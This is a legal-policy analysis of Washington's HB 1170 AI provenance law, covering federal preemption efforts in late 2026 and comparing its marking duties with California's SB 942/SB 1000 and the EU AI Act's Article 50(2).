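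A majority of justices also kept an older balancing test, under which courts can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The extra burden of Washington's law looks small, because several of the largest providers already add the required kind of data. The objection would be stronger if states required incompatible formats. Washington's law makes that less likely because it accepts any commonly supported standard and does not prescribe a list of fields.

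### What the executive branch has done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Those laws could plausibly include HB 1170, depending on how the department views hidden data.

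An executive order doesn't by itself cancel a state statute. It directs federal officials, who must then persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the statute. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC campaigns against preemption, but its position here is ordinary constitutional law. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What’s Next for State AI Regulation*, also cites limits on what the executive branch can do alone, and expects states to remain the main source of new AI rules in the near term.

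The order can still pressure a state through lawsuits and funding. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026 after suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, before any court had ruled on them. Washington's legislature could also have to decide whether to rewrite HB 1170 if federal officials objected to it, even if the state had good arguments.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework only makes recommendations, so it doesn't affect HB 1170 unless Congress acts on them.

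On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, and the theory would be difficult to use against HB 1170. A provider would have to identify a federal rule that conflicts with disclosing truthful data about a picture's origin, and the commission's job includes preventing deception.

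### The June draft and its three-year limit

Congress has much more power than the president to preempt state AI laws, because it can override them by statute. According to a legal commentary published by WLF (2026), preemption will require bipartisan compromise even with all three branches involved.

On June 4, 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years after enactment. It would not have overridden state laws on their use or deployment.

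The draft's effect on HB 1170 would have depended on whether adding provenance data counts as "development". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) suggests that it does. The document lists the watermarking part of California's SB 942 among the laws the draft would preempt. According to the document, a federal standards agency would develop voluntary standards instead. It doesn't mention Washington, but it describes SB 942 as a watermarking duty for companies with over a million monthly users, which is very close to HB 1170.

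Trahan's office wrote that under the draft, states could still regulate activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including its distribution and use. This suggests that the draft would not preempt HB 1170, because an image generator adds provenance data after deployment, each time it makes a picture for a customer. Companies add both signed records and SynthID watermarks to finished pictures, so neither requires them to retrain their models.

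A provider would answer that HB 1170 applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" the system, and that a sponsor's office had specifically described watermarking rules as preempted. Courts give more weight to a statute's text than to one member's explanatory document, so Washington would have had a reasonable case. But the outcome would have been uncertain enough for providers to delay compliance while they litigated.

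Critics objected to the same line between development and deployment for other reasons. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that only developers can make meaningful safety changes, because companies that deploy a model usually can't access its weights or training data. Preserving the states' power over deployment would therefore protect little. This argument is persuasive for a rule about biased hiring software but less so for provenance data, since an app maker can attach a signed record without changing the underlying model.

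Preemption would have suspended enforcement of HB 1170's provenance duties without repealing them. For example, if Congress had enacted the draft on March 1, 2027, Washington could have resumed enforcement in March 2030 unless Congress extended the preemption. The notice rule for government chatbots would very likely have stayed in force throughout, because it regulates how agencies use AI.

### The FRONTIER Act and the position in December 2026

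The sponsors never introduced the June draft as written. According to Capitol Releases, they spent seven weeks revising part of it and narrowed its preemption of state law. The result was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which concerns the most advanced AI models.

Section 9 of the federal bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" covering transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies manage those risks, and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as a cyberattack or loss of control that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

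A duty to mark pictures falls outside all three areas. The closest wording covers disclosure about a model's "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment", but only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A record showing that a particular generator made a picture of a beach does not relate to that risk.

Most covered providers under HB 1170 would also be "developers" under the federal bill, meaning companies that build, code, produce or own a model. This doesn't change the result, because the bill preempts a state rule only if the rule also falls within one of the listed areas. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets, which confirms the narrower aim. It omits SB 942, which the June document listed.

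The ban has an exception for state consumer protection rules for companies deploying AI, provided those rules put no duties on developers concerning model development or release. A provider might cite that condition against Washington, but it matters only if the ban covers HB 1170.

Congress hasn't enacted the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Bills that don't pass expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

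HB 1170 takes effect about four weeks later, so a federal statute is very unlikely to override it before then. A later bill could still bring back the June language on AI development, and the sponsor's treatment of SB 942 shows that lawmakers have considered watermarking rules suitable for preemption.

There is no confirmed lawsuit or federal action against HB 1170. Broadband Breakfast's account of the federal campaign, published on November 29, 2026, mentions the suits over Colorado's law but doesn't mention Washington's. It is a short article, not a search of court dockets, so it can't rule out a case. A provider can challenge the law in federal court before the attorney general enforces it if the provider shows a credible threat that the state will apply the law to it.

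## How the duties compare with California and the European Union

The provider of a large image generator that already complies with California's AI Transparency Act and the European Union's AI Act will need to do very little more to comply with HB 1170. Both laws already apply, and both require more than HB 1170 in most respects. The exceptions are narrow, such as AI crops that change a photo's meaning and speech apps for disabled people.

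### California's act and its 2026 rewrite

California enacted the first version of its act, SB 942, in 2024. It contained the detection tool, visible label option, hidden disclosure and license rule that HB 1170's early drafts borrowed. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

California's AI transparency law took effect on Sunday, August 2, as Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports. Two other accounts date it a day early: *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), by Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, and Maxwell's SFist article, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026), which gives the day as Saturday.

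The provider rules that began that day lasted 59 days, until California enacted SB 1000 on September 30. SB 1000 rewrote them with immediate effect, so most descriptions of the California law from before October 2026 are out of date.

California's enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) removes the million-user threshold and covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. A developer with 200,000 monthly users therefore has duties in California but not in Washington.

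SB 1000 also ended the visible label option. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* had required providers to offer users a clear and conspicuous label that was extremely hard to remove. Becker argued that such labels can imply that all unlabeled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

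The hidden disclosure remains and is now the act's main requirement. It must contain the facts listed in HB 1170's early drafts and also show whether the system created or altered the content. It can instead link to a permanent web page that gives these facts. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", and it must work with widely recognized industry standards.

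Providers must still offer a free public tool, now called a "disclosure verification tool". It works much like the old detection tool, but a provider can send users to a suitable third-party tool instead of building one.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes a draft that would only have shortened the deadline for revoking a license from 96 to 72 hours. Under the final text, a provider that knows a licensee has broken the marking function has 72 hours to end the license or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't report back, the provider must tell the state attorney general.

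The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. SB 1000 bars them from continuing a case filed under the August rules if the conduct is now lawful, such as a failure to offer visible labels.

AB 853 also added duties for companies that don't make generators:

- **Large platforms, from January 1, 2027.** Social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must look for standard-compliant provenance data, show users that it exists and let them inspect it. They can't knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.
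- **Sites that host AI models for download, from January 1, 2027.** They can't knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the hidden disclosure.
- **Makers of cameras, phones and recorders, from January 1, 2028.** New devices must embed provenance data by default. Maxwell described this as a rule for devices manufactured in California, but the statute covers devices produced for sale there.

### The European Union's marking rule

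Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It covers text as well as images, video and audio, and it applies regardless of how many users a system has. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. That limit resembles the reasonableness test in HB 1170, but Article 50(2) describes the required result in more detail.

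The duty doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing, such as correcting the spelling in an email, or where it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Unlike Washington's definition of "materially altered", the exception treats a change in meaning as significant in itself, so a small edit that reverses what a photo shows should need a mark.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a provider can comply with the EU law. For images, video and audio, HB 1170 accepts one layer of marking, but the code normally requires two, digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single method yet meets all four of the EU law's requirements.

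Plain text can't carry metadata, so the EU code asks only for a watermark, and only in passages of more than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may restrict the text detector to verified experts. Providers don't have to add visible marks, but they do have to make detection available. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) lists users, authorities, researchers and news organizations among those who should be able to check content.

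The code is voluntary. The European Commission considers it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and a company that chooses another method has to justify it to national regulators case by case. However, signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, according to the code. By the end of July, about 190 organizations had signed at least one of its two sections. The European Commission (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories of the section for providers.

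The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, gave systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to comply, while newer systems had to comply from August 2 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That transition period has now ended. It never applied to the separate duty to label deepfakes visibly, which falls on those who use AI systems to make them, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026).

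According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2, although the Commission recommends it where feasible. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The three laws side by side

| | Washington | California, since September 30, 2026 | EU, Article 50(2) |
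|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Makers of systems with over 1,000,000 monthly users that Washington consumers can use for personal purposes | Makers of any generative AI system publicly accessible in the state | Providers of systems that generate synthetic content, if offered in the EU |
| Which content | Images, video and audio, created or materially altered | Images, video and audio, created or altered, except by listed minor edits | Images, video, audio and text, except standard editing and insubstantial changes |
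| What data | Enough to assess whether the provider's system made or materially altered the content | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier, created or altered | A machine-readable mark that the content is artificial; usually two layers under the code |
| Detection tool | Not expressly required | Free public tool, the provider's own or a third party's | Content must be detectable; the code requires a detection mechanism |
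| Visible label | No | No | Not from providers; separate rule for deepfakes |
| Platforms and devices | No duties | Platforms from January 1, 2027; devices from January 1, 2028 | No duties |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsels | Market surveillance authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $7,500 per violation | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
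| Start date | February 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026; older systems December 2, 2026 |

China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require a visible label on content that might mislead people and a hidden label in the metadata. They also require platforms to check for the metadata. A company that follows only the three laws in the table could release a realistic AI portrait without a visible label, but it generally couldn't in China.

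### A generator that already complies in California and the EU

Suppose an image generator has 40 million monthly users, some with personal subscriptions and some with corporate accounts. Every picture has a hidden watermark and a C2PA record with the facts California requires, and anyone can check a picture for free on the company's website. Google's practice is close to this. It signed the EU code in July and uses C2PA records and its own SynthID watermark, as Massin (2026) wrote for the company in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

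This generator already meets nearly all of HB 1170, because its C2PA record identifies the provider's system and satisfies the durability duty. If Washington also requires a tool for reading provenance data, the free checker meets that requirement. Washington requires nothing for corporate accounts, but California has no business-to-business exclusion.

The company has to confirm that it marks pictures for people in Washington. If it turned the feature on only for users in California and Europe, it would have to extend it to Washington by February 1, 2027, which should only require a change of settings.

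Checking which edits are marked is harder, because the three laws exempt different edits. California exempts a closed list of minor modifications, whether or not they change the meaning, and every other alteration counts, however small. Washington's list is longer, adding "applying filters" and "resampling", but a listed edit may lose its exemption if it significantly changes the content or meaning.

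| Edit by an AI tool | California | EU | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer colors in a photo of a protest | No mark needed | No mark needed | No mark needed |
| One rewritten placard in the same photo | Mark needed | Probably needed | Unclear |
| Crop that removes one of two politicians shaking hands | No mark needed | Unclear | Probably needed |
| Filter that reshapes a face | Mark needed | Probably needed | Probably needed |

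The crop is the only case where Washington may require a mark that California doesn't. A company that programmed California's list into its software would leave the cropped photo unmarked and could face a claim in Washington. The simplest solution is to add the record after every AI edit, including color changes. The drawback for photographers is that a social network might then put an AI label on a real picture that someone only brightened. A record that lists the actual edit reduces that risk if the network reads the details.

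A company that designed its marking only for Europe would also need to check that the mark identifies whose system made the content. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires only that the mark show the content is artificial, so a generic "AI-generated" tag could be enough for that part of the EU rule and still fail in Washington. The signature on a C2PA record would normally provide the identification, because its certificate identifies the signer.

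### A provider covered only in Washington

Few providers will be subject to Washington's law but not California's, now that California has no user threshold. Almost any generator with a million users that is open to the public in Washington is also open to the public in California. A company could avoid California's law by blocking users there, but it would lose a much larger market than Washington's.

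Suppose a speech app for people who can't talk has 1.2 million monthly users and isn't offered in the EU. The user types, and the app reads the words aloud in a synthetic copy of the user's former voice. California exempts systems whose main purpose is assistive technology until January 1, 2029, and penalizes companies $50,000 for falsely claiming to qualify. HB 1170 has no such exemption, and synthetic speech is audio, so only Washington's law would apply to the app for the 23 months before California's exemption ends.

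The app maker's duties would be fairly light. When a user saves a voice message as a file, the app could attach a C2PA record that identifies the app, and recipients could read it with free software. The maker wouldn't need to add a watermark, version number or time stamp, run a public checker, or monitor licensees' reports. For speech played straight through a phone's loudspeaker, the maker could rely on the reasonableness limit.

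Even the record raises a problem, because it reveals to everyone who receives the message that the speaker probably has a disability. The maker could cite the act's clause on information about identifiable people. The attorney general would reply that the record describes the app, not the user. That reading gives the user little protection, since friends and employers know who sent the message. California's temporary exemption avoids this result, and Washington's Legislature could copy it before February.

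### What Washington's law adds

Washington's attorney general can't sue under California's act, and California's enforcers don't represent people in Washington. Without HB 1170, Washington's attorney general would have to prove that leaving a picture unmarked was unfair or deceptive, which would be difficult if the company had never promised to mark it.

The potential penalties also differ greatly. Take the portrait app that left out provenance data for a month, during which people in Washington made 400,000 portraits. If each day is one violation, as California's text suggests, the maximum there for a single continuing fault is $150,000 for 30 days, or about $1.8 million for a full year, which a large AI company could treat as a minor expense. In Washington, the maximum for the month could be anywhere from $7,500 to a theoretical $3 billion, so a provider can't work out its maximum penalty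 in advance the way it can in California.

California's law offers more certainty and has many more potential plaintiffs, since any city attorney or county counsel can sue. Washington relies on one office with a limited budget to enforce its own. If that office never sues, HB 1170 adds very little to what California already requires of the same companies.

HB 1170 also adds a rule that doesn't depend on California's legislature, which showed with SB 1000 how quickly it can rewrite its act. If California later repealed the hidden disclosure requirement, large providers would still have to include provenance data under HB 1170. People in Washington would have less than they do now, though, because HB 1170 doesn't expressly require a tool and places no duties on platforms.

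HB 1170 is a less reliable backup if a court ruling or federal statute blocks California's law. A Ninth Circuit decision against California's hidden disclosure requirement would probably also decide a challenge to Washington's, and a broad federal preemption law could suspend both states' rules.

California's platform rule may make more difference to social network users in Washington than HB 1170. It starts a month earlier and addresses the step where most provenance data is lost. Washington users will benefit only if platforms introduce the feature nationwide. HB 1170 does not require platforms to do this, though California's rule can encourage it.

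### The complaint about overlapping state laws

Technology companies objected to this kind of overlap before HB 1170 passed. Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, said complying with one state's bill could mean violating another's, which was "just an impossible place to be". *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (Sanford, 2026) also reported Amy Harris's argument that HB 1170's definitions conflicted with other states' laws.

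Harris had a point about the House text, since California didn't use the computing and revenue tests it contained. The Senate's changes made Washington's threshold match California's, but California dropped its own six months after Ferguson signed the bill. The two states' definitions of "provenance data" also diverged. Washington's is almost word for word the one in AB 853, but SB 1000 replaced California's with a narrower one that requires a format compatible with widely adopted standards. A private watermark can therefore be provenance data in Washington but not in California.

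These differences cost companies money because lawyers and engineers have to test the same edit against three rules, and test it again whenever a legislature changes one. A company that built a visible label feature for August 2 learned 59 days later that California no longer required it. Meta signed the EU code but warned about "additional regulatory complexity for providers" and about people seeing too many different labels, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026).

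In their final versions, none of the three laws appears to forbid anything that another requires, so a provider can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. Downey's stronger claim therefore doesn't hold for these versions. The EU code's three chairs for provider rules called those rules "aligned" with California's in a statement that Becker's office published. Becker told a television station that his bill had created a global standard. That gives the bill too much credit, because the EU adopted its AI Act before California passed SB 942, but one set of technical tools now covers most of the work of complying with all three.

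Washington's extra requirements also fall on the companies best able to meet them. California's rules cover even a two-person startup, while HB 1170 applies only to providers with more than a million monthly users and lets them cite cost as a defense. TechNet's positions suggest that large companies can accept both laws. TechNet testified for the final approach in Washington and took a "support if amended" position on SB 1000, which had no registered opposition when the Assembly committee considered it in June.

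Washington could remove much of the remaining duplication by treating compliance with California's hidden disclosure rule as compliance with section 2. The January 2026 draft of HB 1170 did something similar for detection tools, but the final act has no such clause. With such a clause, however, Washington's rule would change whenever California's did, unless the Legislature tied it to the California text as of a fixed date.
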